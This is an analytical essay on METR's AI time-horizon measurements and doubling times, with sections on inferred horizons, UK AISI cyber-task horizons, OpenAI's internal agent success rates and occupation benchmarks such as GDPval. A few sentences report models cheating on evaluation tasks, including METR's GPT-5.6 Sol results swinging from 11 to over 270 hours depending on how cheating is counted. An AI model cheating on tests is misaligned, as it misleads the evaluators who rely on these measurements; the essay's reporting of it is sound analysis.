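From o3 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon on the first suite tripled, while the 80% horizon grew by only about a third. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports 80% horizons of 20 minutes for o3 and 25 for GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 27 minutes for Opus 4.5. The 80% horizon then rose to 70 minutes with Opus 4.6, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview at 4 hours on METR's 80% chart. The new tasks and the March correction may explain part of this jump.

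*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, included a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The curve put the 80% horizon at about 4 hours by the end of 2025. In August 2025, one reader of tdo's posts took GPT-5's 25 minutes as strong evidence against the curve and could not see how any model would manage eight times as much that year. No model did, but if Naam's figure is right, one reached 4 hours within months of the date on the curve.

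### Why the starting year changes the doubling time

METR has published several doubling times for the 50% horizon, and people quote each of them as "the" METR trend. They differ in the task suite and in the release date of the first model included in the fit.

| Models in the fit | First suite (95% interval) | Suite 1.1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Released since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
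| Released since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Released since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR usually quotes the 196 days as "seven months". The two entries in the top row agree partly because METR ran no model from before 2023 on the new suite and reused the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The original plot showed a doubling every seven months, not every four as Newsroom America writes. Four months is closer to the 131 days for models since 2023.

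If the horizon had grown at a steady rate, the starting year would hardly matter. Using the later values in the series where they exist, and earlier ones for GPT-2 and Claude 3 Opus, the growth from one model to another looks like this:

| From | To | 50% horizon | Months between releases | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-4 | 2 s to 4 min | 49 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | 4 min to 4 min | 12 | no growth |
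| Claude 3 Opus | o1 | 4 min to 40 min | 9 | 2.7 |
| o1 | GPT-5 | 40 min to 3 h | 8 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 h to 12 h | 6 | 3.0 |

A line fitted from 2019 averages four slow years, a pause and two fast years. A line fitted from 2023 leaves out the slow years but includes the pause. A line fitted from 2024 covers only the fast years, so it is about as steep as any fit to these data could be. METR gives no uncertainty interval for the 2024 fit.

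In 2024 the time horizon of the leading models rose from 4 minutes to 40. Most of that rise was between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely increases with task length. The rate of one doubling every 2.7 months between Claude 3 Opus and o1 therefore probably overstates how quickly the models improved.

That can't explain everything, because the pace stayed high after the models left that range. From o1 to GPT-5 the horizon doubled every 3.7 months, about twice as fast as between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The last row of the table is much less certain, because the interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time after GPT-5 would be eight months at the lower end and 1.3 months at the upper end.

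### What the new tasks added

On the first suite alone, starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 shortens the doubling time from 196 to 109 days. Switching to suite 1.1 shortens it further, to 89 days. So most of the apparent speed-up was already present in the old tasks, and the new ones made it look larger.

For models released since 2023, METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from 165 days with the first suite to 131 days with suite 1.1. METR notes that the new figure lies within the old interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval describes how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks in suite 1.1 were also in the first suite. The shift is large given that overlap, which fits METR's suspicion that the added tasks have a somewhat different spread of difficulty.

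METR also had to rule out its new testing software as the cause. It ran five models on the original tasks in both the old system, Vivaria, and the new one, Inspect. Results were lower in Inspect for GPT-4o (6.0 minutes, against 9.2 in Vivaria), o3 (78 against 94) and Opus 4.5 (270 against 289), but higher for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (164 against 122). The differences for GPT-4o and o3 were larger than chance would explain, perhaps because Vivaria's scaffold or prompts suited them better.

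From GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, these figures give 5.0 doublings in the old software and 5.5 in the new. The difference of half a doubling over a year and a half is small, but it is in the same direction as the effect of changing the tasks. METR also ran three models on the new tasks in both systems and found almost no difference.

The fit on suite 1.1 also uses fewer models. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and 11 of those count as leading models for the trend, down from 17. It left out some models because companies had withdrawn them, and others because they were too far behind the best to affect the trend line.

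### Claude Mythos Preview and the end of suite 1.1

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR puts the task length at which Mythos Preview succeeds half the time at 16 hours or more. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a newsletter article on the result, makes a weaker claim, that the model completed some tasks that take skilled people roughly 16 hours. Much weaker models can also do this. For example, a model with a 4-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 passes nearly a quarter of its attempts at 16-hour tasks.

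The suite could not measure how far beyond. Suppose that all 31 of its long tasks take 12 hours and that the slope of the success curve is 0.5. A model with a 16-hour horizon would then pass about 17 of them, and a model with a horizon four times as long, 64 hours, would pass only about seven more.

Ordinary faults could double or halve the estimated horizon if they changed three or four results. Most of the 31 task lengths are estimates, which can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. A few tasks may have broken scoring programs, and a few passes may come from undetected cheating.

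Because "at least 16 hours" is a lower bound, it can't be used to calculate a growth rate. Mythos Preview was 0.4 doublings ahead of Opus 4.6 if the true value was 16 hours, which would be a modest step, and 2.4 doublings ahead if it was 64 hours, which would be a very big one. The chart therefore supported neither the people who called the result a sudden take-off nor those who called it business as usual.

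When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June, it got results ranging from 11 to more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. It also listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a measured horizon. An evaluation involves about a thousand runs. In theory this should take about a day, but it takes at least one or two weeks because METR has to fix broken tasks and review suspicious runs. METR warns that it doesn't test every notable model, so a model's absence from the chart isn't evidence about its ability.

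### Horizons inferred from other benchmarks

Because there were no reliable measurements of the strongest models, some analysts calculated time horizons from other tests. They usually start with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for which Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number using item response theory.

Analysts then look at models that have both an ECI score and a METR horizon and work out how the two are related. According to Naam, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If model A has an index score E_A and a measured horizon h_A, the inferred horizon of model B is

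h_B = h_A × 2^((E_B − E_A)/5)

A model that scores ten points higher would get a horizon four times as long, without attempting a single one of METR's tasks.

Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's own index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours. Naam reproduces this estimate but argues that such figures are a poor guide to real work, because the success rates that AI companies report for their own research are far lower.

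An inferred horizon has weaknesses that a measured one lacks, even as a prediction of what METR would measure. The most serious is that the index behind it can rise for reasons unrelated to long tasks. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an Epoch AI analysis by Jaeho Lee, gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software benchmarks alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 167.

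If the horizon doubles with every five points, the overall scores imply that Astra's horizon is about 30% longer than Fable's, while the software scores imply that Fable's is about 50% longer than Astra's. The five-point rule comes from the overall index and may not hold for the software index. But METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so an estimate based on the overall score is higher for Astra partly because of its mathematics results.

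The method also assumes that the relationship between index and horizon holds beyond the range where it has been checked. Before November, there were no reliable horizons above 16 hours to estimate it from. If a doubling at that level takes six index points instead of five, a model ten points ahead has a horizon 3.2 times as long rather than four times. That error is modest, but it grows as the gap in index points widens.

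Inferred horizons can't confirm that horizons grow exponentially, because the formula turns any steady rise in the index into exponential growth, regardless of how the models would do on long tasks. Inferred values are useful for filling gaps between measurements and for checking whether a surprising measurement is plausible, but they shouldn't be plotted on METR's chart as if they were measurements.

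### The update of November 2026

METR replaced its overstretched suite on 20 November 2026. The new evaluation, by Kinniment and colleagues, has much longer tasks and mainly tests abilities that could speed up AI research.

In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He also reports that the length of tasks the leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The "working week" is a rounded, third-hand figure, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it can be compared with the earlier series.

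Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February, and Astra came out seven months later. Over that time, doubling every 3.6 months would have raised the horizon to 46 hours. Doubling every 89 days would have raised it to 63 hours, every 131 days to 37 hours, and every seven months, the 2019 to 2023 rate, to only 24 hours. If a working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the horizon doubled about every four months. The figure for Opus 4.6 is too uncertain to rule out the neighbouring rates, but the result fits poorly with a return to the 2019 to 2023 rate.

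It also agrees with Todd's rough estimate of 30 to 40 hours. This is mildly encouraging for horizons inferred from an index, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the rule for converting an index into hours depends on METR's earlier horizons.

Models fail enough of the longer tasks for METR to put an upper limit on their horizons again, but it is still hard to know how long the tasks take people. Newsroom America describes the new task lengths as estimates. If they are no more accurate than METR's earlier estimates, a task listed at 40 hours could plausibly take a person anywhere from 10 to 160 hours. As with the earlier suites, such errors could change both the newest models' horizons and the doubling time.

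### Two tasks that need judgement

Newsroom America describes two tasks in the update that call for judgement.

METR's staff scored evaluations designed by AI and found none of them useful. METR designs evaluations itself, so the scorers knew what they would want from a colleague. Faisal likewise reports that no model met the required standard on work that needs judgement. Such a result depends on where the standard is set, and it doesn't show how close the best designs came to meeting it.

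In the second task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task has little to do with software, but researchers constantly need the skill it tests, telling good arguments from bad ones when no experiment or program can settle the matter. A model without that skill may still carry out a week of well-specified programming, but it would be a poor choice for deciding which programming is worth doing.

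The article's explanation for the gap is that reinforcement learning, which companies have used to improve their models' coding and mathematics, requires a quick and reliable signal of success. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. A program can test a patch in seconds, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was the right choice, and people may disagree about it even then.

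Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who will join the faculty at UC Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He thought much more work was needed. Two tasks are a small sample, and neither yields a time horizon. The results show a weakness in 2026 models but not how fast it is shrinking. To measure that, METR would need results from several generations of models on the same tasks.

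### Has progress sped up, or has the instrument changed?

In April, Lee wrote that nobody could tell whether the acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artifact. He was right about those months, because his doubt concerned Opus 4.6, whose estimate had a very wide confidence interval. The evidence for the acceleration around 2024 is much better. It appears on METR's first task suite, before any tasks were added, and across more than a dozen leading models rather than one or two.

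Other measures also show acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found it on three metrics, which suggests that METR's choice of tasks did not cause it. Progress on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems, did not accelerate in the same way. Epoch AI thinks this may be because models work on those problems without outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. It also says that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models, too little to detect a change of pace with confidence.

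The three metrics that did accelerate are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that companies have deliberately worked on these areas, where answers are easy to check, and that the speed-up may be less general than it looks. Epoch AI's metrics and METR's horizons therefore agree about only one kind of work. Their agreement would be stronger evidence of a general speed-up if it also covered tasks such as judging philosophical arguments.

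METR found that Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, so the comparison again depends on the starting year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

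For these tasks, the finding that horizons doubled faster does not depend on counting in hours. Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores, which measure the odds of success rather than hours, follow METR's published values almost exactly. Some other measure might still have risen steadily over the same period if, as Lewis argues, no measure of AI capability has equal units.

Together, these results suggest that progress likely did accelerate around 2024 on software tasks that a program can check. The doubling time fell from roughly seven months to roughly four, though changes in how it was measured exaggerated the drop somewhat. There is no good evidence of a second acceleration in 2026. The November update's doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, almost the same as the 109 days measured on METR's first suite for models released since 2024, and longer than the 89 days on suite 1.1.

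There is no sign of a slowdown either, although some people expected one. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January figures, put growth at about ten times a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about three times before 2024. The post predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of the computing budget. While that share is small, a company can multiply its spending on reinforcement learning several times without spending much more in total. Once the share is large, that spending can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

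A horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 would have to double 2.1 times to reach 170 hours, or about a month of full-time work. That would happen in April 2027 if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, and in October 2027 if it doubled every 196 days, the long-run rate.

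## Other domains and real work inside companies

Nearly all the tasks behind METR's trend are automatically graded software tasks. Researchers have calculated time horizons for other kinds of work to see whether the result holds there too. AI companies have also begun to count how often agents succeed at the jobs their staff give them.

### Horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine benchmarks, including tests of competition mathematics, science questions, video understanding, computer use and self-driving. METR combined published scores with whatever was known about how long the problems take people, rather than running new experiments, so the individual horizons are rougher than those from its own suite.

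On most of the reasoning and coding benchmarks, the best models of mid-2025 had 50% horizons of about an hour or more. On computer use, where an agent works through a screen, mouse and keyboard, the horizon was only about two minutes. Horizons grew exponentially in most fields, typically doubling about every four months, but self-driving improved much more slowly.

OSWorld, one of the computer-use tests, was a set of simple jobs in ordinary desktop programs. According to the essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, people completed about 73% of the jobs, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems in 2025 completed a little over 40%. Models that could often write a program that would take a person an hour failed most of these two-minute jobs with menus and spreadsheets.

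METR suspected that poor tools caused part of the gap, and a later result supports this. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 had scored 75% on a revised version of OSWorld, slightly above the human score. Such a gap can close quickly if the obstacle is the interface rather than the work itself.

The essay also gives an example in the opposite direction. In seconds, a model can find a fact in a text that would take a person days to read. The task is long for people because of how fast they read, a limitation models don't have. A horizon measured on reading tasks would be enormous but would give little information about performance on other tasks.

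METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If a field is 100 times behind software and improves at the same rate, it is 6.6 doublings behind, or a little over two years at four months per doubling. If it improves more slowly, as self-driving did, the gap widens. Forecasting another field from the software horizon therefore requires separate evidence about the size of the gap and the field's rate of growth.

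### How messiness affects success

Even within software, agents do worse on messier tasks. Kwa and colleagues measured how much worse by counting how many of 16 features of messiness each task had, such as a limited resource, a changing environment or mistakes that can't be undone.

The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

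They then compared each task's success rate with the rate its length predicted. Each additional feature went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. At that rate, a task with six of the features would have a success rate about 32 points lower than a task of the same length with two. That is most of the difference between a task that models usually pass and one that they usually fail.

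The rule can't hold for much messier work. Going from the average task to a research paper with a score of 12 would lower the success rate by about 70 percentage points, which is impossible for any task that models pass less than 70% of the time. The success rate beyond a score of 8 is unknown.

Success rose at a similar pace on the messier and tidier tasks, but even the messier ones are tidy compared with office work. Lee points out that at work it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, goals change as people learn more, and colleagues may disagree about whether the finished job is good. A task can be scored automatically only if someone has settled all of this beforehand.

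### The UK's cyber measurements

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the longest-running series of time horizons outside METR. It tests models on cybersecurity, which METR's suite also covers, but uses its own tasks and expert times.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and 50% on average by late 2025. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability.

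Three months later AISI put the doubling time of the 80% horizon at 4.7 months. At that rate a horizon grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with 2.8-fold if it doubles every eight months. AISI calculated the newer figure from late 2024 onwards, when reasoning models appeared, and METR's trend is also faster when measured from a late starting date.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes AISI as saying it is unclear whether their results are part of a new, faster trend. Two models are not enough to decide. AISI also describes the exponential curve as an imperfect model, not a prediction or a law.

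The values also apply only under AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens and, by AISI's own account, only to tasks similar to those in its "narrow cyber suite". AISI measures task length by how long experts take and METR by how long newcomers take, so their hours are not interchangeable, though their growth rates can be compared.

AISI also runs longer exercises in which an agent has to complete 32 steps to get through a simulated company network. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%.

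In the best single run AISI reported in March 2026, an agent completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%). A human expert would need an estimated 14 hours for the whole exercise but only about six for those 22 steps, because the later steps take longer. Counting steps would therefore make the agent look much closer to finishing than it was. Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the exercise, in three of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so even a complete run is weaker evidence about attacks on a protected company.

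### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

AISI and METR choose their test tasks, while OpenAI has examined what its research staff ask agents to do in their own work. That work includes the unclear requests, shared systems and changing plans that test designers remove.

OpenAI described the method in September 2026. An AI agent classified records of the staff's sessions with coding agents, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

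That first analysis counted tasks as successes even when a person had stepped in to help the agent, whereas METR's agents get no such help. Over the preceding six months, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

In its November update, OpenAI estimates that from March to October the success rate of agents working on their own rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. According to Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, OpenAI updated its methodology, so the September and November figures should not be joined into one series.

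Success rates vary greatly with the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The broad categories overlap with the specific tasks.

| Work | Level | Agents' success rate |
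|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | Specific task | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | Specific task | 72% |
| Communication | Broad category | 69% |
| Analysis | Broad category | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | Broad category | 43% |
| Launching training runs | Specific task | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | Specific task | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | Specific task | 25% |

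The success rate is 11 points lower in the longer band of tasks than in the shorter one, and 54 points lower for writing code for serving models than for monitoring training runs. Length may explain some of the larger difference, if monitoring jobs tend to be shorter. Still, the type of job probably predicts an agent's success at OpenAI better than the number of hours does.

### From success rates to a workplace horizon

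OpenAI's two bands are enough to roughly fit the kind of logistic curve METR uses. The geometric midpoints of the bands are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and the success rates at those two lengths determine the curve's slope and horizon.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Slope of the curve | 0.69 | 0.46 |
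| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon rose by 1.4 doublings in seven months, or one every five months, slightly slower than METR's recent trend. The 80% horizon hardly moved because agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve.

But the 80% figures are very sensitive to small changes in the success rates. Agents succeeded less than half the time in both bands, so reaching 80% means extending the curve a long way. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes and would have doubled about every six months, while the 50% horizon would barely have changed.

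### Naam's argument

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks such data show that the famous charts are wrong about real work. He puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes inside OpenAI and around nine minutes inside Google, which published a similar chart for a single period when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. His OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools. The unadjusted figure in the table is also 16 minutes, which is partly a coincidence.

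He compares these figures with horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The extrapolated 80% horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, which implies horizons of about nine and six hours, respectively. He says the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates real task lengths by more than a factor of 100.

He says this happens because benchmark designers need tasks that a program can grade as a success or a failure, which leaves them with unusually clear-cut work. He doesn't accuse METR or the forecasters of bad faith. They built their models before any company had released data on real use, and he thinks they should now update.

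If workplace horizons grew as fast as benchmark horizons, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only about 20 months, or five doublings at four months each. Naam therefore relies on a second claim, that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. If it kept growing at the rate in the table, five doublings would take almost eight years.

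Much of the argument therefore depends on the least certain number in the data. The workplace horizon in the table grew at nearly the benchmark rate at 50% success. A widening gap at 80% success would still matter to anyone who needs reliable agents, but changing one success rate by three percentage points would remove most of that gap.

The size of the gap is better supported than its growth, but part of the gap comes from the extrapolation. Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours on METR's chart, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Newer models would presumably score higher, but Naam's ratio of 33 assumes that the index can be used to estimate how much higher.

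### Whose hours?

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes newcomers, but OpenAI's researchers know their own code and systems. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the same ratio held at OpenAI, a task that takes an insider 16 minutes would be between 80 minutes and 4.8 hours long on METR's scale.

The upper end would fully close the gap with Mythos Preview's four hours, while the lower end would leave a factor of three. Against Naam's extrapolated nine hours, a factor of about two to seven would remain. Naam considers this reply himself, but he puts the difference between experts and generally skilled programmers at up to ten times and notes that the gap is larger than that.

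The reply works only if OpenAI's estimates are of how long insiders would take. In its September post, OpenAI describes them as the time "a human would take", which could mean the researcher who gave the agent the job or a competent engineer seeing the code for the first time. If it means the engineer, the estimates need no adjustment, and most of Naam's gap remains.

### A changing mix of tasks

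Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and their choices change as the agents improve. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these changes may account for part of the rise in success.

The effect could be large. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring jobs and 25% on jobs that involve writing code for serving models, and researchers give them only these two kinds of job. If the share of monitoring jobs rises from 20% to 40%, overall success rises from 36% to 47%, even though the agents have not improved at either kind.

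It could equally work the other way. In September OpenAI observed that staff were delegating longer and more high-level tasks over time. Separating the tasks by length removes some of this effect, but a three-hour job in October may be harder than one in March. In that case, the figures understate the agents' improvement, and Naam's slow growth at 80% may partly reflect researchers assigning harder tasks over time.

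OpenAI could separate the two effects by calculating what the October success rate would have been with the March mix of tasks. Better still, it could give new agents a fixed sample of old requests, as METR does when it runs successive models on one suite. But old requests would bring back the problem of contamination.

### Requests that nobody could complete

Someone has completed or at least checked nearly every task in METR's suite. By contrast, researchers give agents jobs without knowing whether the jobs are possible, and sometimes without having decided exactly what they want. They can do this because they lose little when an attempt fails.

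Such requests cap the success rate, much as the maintainers' rejection of human patches did in the SWE-bench study. If one request in ten were impossible at every length, the October rates on the possible ones would be 51% and 39%, and the same calculation would put the 80% horizon at 26 minutes instead of 16. If one in five were impossible, the horizon would be 44 minutes.

Impossible requests would therefore have to be very common to raise the horizon to several hours by themselves. Naam already allowed for them in his figure, and he says the size of the adjustment hardly changes his overall conclusions.

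It is also unclear which tasks should count as impossible. Engineers usually ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. If an agent guesses wrong instead, an evaluator could blame the request, but the agent has still failed at an ordinary part of the job. Removing every ambiguous request from OpenAI's data would turn it into another benchmark of clearly specified tasks.

### Estimates by AI models

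An AI agent judged which of OpenAI's sessions succeeded, and the human times are estimates, probably also made by a model. Errors in either could change the horizon.

Nobody can say in advance whether the time estimates will be too long or too short. AI models' estimates were longer than people's own figures for WeirdML and shorter for the NanoGPT contest. A constant error would change the horizons but not their growth rate.

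Random errors in the time estimates instead make the fitted curve too flat, which makes the 80% horizon too short. If some tasks in the two-to-four-hour band really take 30 minutes and others take ten hours, the success rates in neighbouring bands become more alike. With a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours, a slope of 0.6 instead of 0.46 would give an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

Errors in judging success are more likely to overstate the agents' success rate than to understate it. According to TechRadar's report on OpenAI's study, work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. A classifier given only the session record may miss a mistake that the researcher finds a week later. Excluding uncertain outcomes may also raise the measured success rate, if agents fail more often at work that is hard to check.

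OpenAI could test all this by timing staff on a random sample of requests and having people review the agents' results. Until someone does, the workplace horizons are best treated as correct to within a factor of several. Even with that much error, agents at OpenAI are far from completing day-long jobs at 80% reliability, as the researchers count hours. But the estimates are too imprecise to show how much of the gap between these horizons and METR's comes from messy work and how much from a different way of counting hours.

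### Why staff use agents that often fail

Researchers at OpenAI find agents useful even though they are unreliable. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024, according to Infobae.

OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. These percentages are uncertain because the trades were hypothetical and the respondents work for the company that makes the agents. But the high values are consistent with failed attempts doing little harm. More than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once at busy times, and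 someone running four agents can discard two results and still come out ahead.

This works only if checking a result takes much less time than producing it. A glance may be enough to check a training run that an agent is watching, but carefully reviewing new code that has to serve millions of users can take nearly as long as writing it.

The success rates also leave out the work that researchers keep for themselves. In September, high-level planning was still a minimal share of what agents wrote. Researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but some pretraining researchers said they developed ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, together with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, staff still considered themselves better than the agents at choosing research directions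 and judging the quality of code, data and writing. Models also did poorly on this kind of judgement in METR's November tests. One staff member doubted that people would keep this advantage.

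## From task success to the automation of job families

OpenAI's records cover one kind of staff at one company. Researchers estimate how much of accounting, law or nursing AI could do by testing it on tasks from official lists of what people in each occupation do. The main tests of this kind have produced success rates from 2.5% to about 70%, mostly with models from 2025.

### Occupations as lists of tasks

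The US Department of Labor maintains O*NET, a database that groups occupations into job families, such as management, legal work or office support, and lists the tasks in each occupation. Version 29.2 has 18,786 tasks. Data entry keyers have nine, and the one that takes most of their time is reading source documents and entering the data. O*NET also has ratings of each task's importance, relevance and frequency.

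If an AI system's success depended only on task length, its time horizon would translate into the share of an occupation's hours that it could handle:

A = Σ wᵢ p(tᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the share of working hours spent on task i, tᵢ is the task's usual length, and p is the success rate at that length, read from a fitted curve like METR's.

O*NET doesn't record how many hours workers spend on each task or how long the task takes to complete once. Frequency is a poor substitute for hours, since a ten-minute task done every workday takes 50 minutes a week, while a task done once a week may take a whole day. Length is hard to assign because one entry covers very different pieces of work. In its January report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) gives the example of debugging, which can mean fixing a small error or reworking an entire codebase.

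The lists also leave out how tasks depend on one another. An accountant can't finish the annual report until the figures are right, but the lists give these tasks separate entries. The sum above also treats them as separate, so it can't show how often the whole job gets done.

### GDPval: finished work, judged by experts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark OpenAI introduced in September 2025, uses O*NET to choose its occupations. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total pay among those that are mostly digital, meaning that at least 60% of their tasks, weighted by the O*NET ratings, can be done on a computer. This gave 44 occupations.

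Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each with a request, any necessary files and a finished product. The main results use 220 of these, with a median length of five hours. Other professionals from the same occupation compared the AI's product with the human one, without being told which was which.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its products rated as good as the human version or better. GPT-5's win rate was 39%. Both models date from the summer of 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do. Win rates were highest on tasks of less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

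A product that loses such a comparison may still be usable. When other experts reviewed products that had lost for GPT-5, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". They rated about 29% of these products bad or catastrophic, and preferred the model's version in 23% of cases. GPT-5 did not win 61% of its comparisons. If the 29% share applies to all of those products, only about 18% of its work was unfit for use.

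GDPval is also easier than office work in that each request contains the full context. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. The benchmark also excludes work that depends on conversations with other people, proprietary software or extensive unwritten knowledge.

### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

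One month later, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test with a much lower result. The researchers bought samples of past work from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and added some from elsewhere. The 240 projects include product design, architecture, game development, video and data analysis. The people who did them took a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9.

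An agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished project. Evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects, or about six.

The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they judged well, because agreement is easy when nearly every project fails. Two people who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. The low score itself is more convincing, because even fairly careless evaluators would be unlikely to reject hundreds of acceptable projects.

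Mazeika and colleagues used Upwork's categories because they found O*NET less suited to freelance work. Their projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. They left out physical work, projects that require contact with other people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out back-end programming, because evaluators couldn't easily inspect it on the test platform. The index therefore contains little of the work agents did best, and its 2.5% can't be applied to a job family.

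### The MIT survey: thousands of written tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech, covered far more occupations with much smaller tests. GPT-4 first picked out the O*NET tasks on which a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. That left 11,768 of the 18,786 tasks (63%), many of them only partly text-based. GPT-5 then wrote concrete examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed for an answer.

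The published data cover 6,648 tasks and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. The models answered in at most 700 words. Workers recruited online, each with at least six months in the occupation, rated the answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 means the answer just meets the minimum requirements and a manager could use it without edits. The workers also estimated how long each task would take a person.

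By that standard, 60% of answers passed. The pass rate fell to 49.7% when the answer had to match an average worker's and to 27% when it had to be better. Longer tasks went only slightly worse. With T as the human time in minutes, the fitted curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀ T

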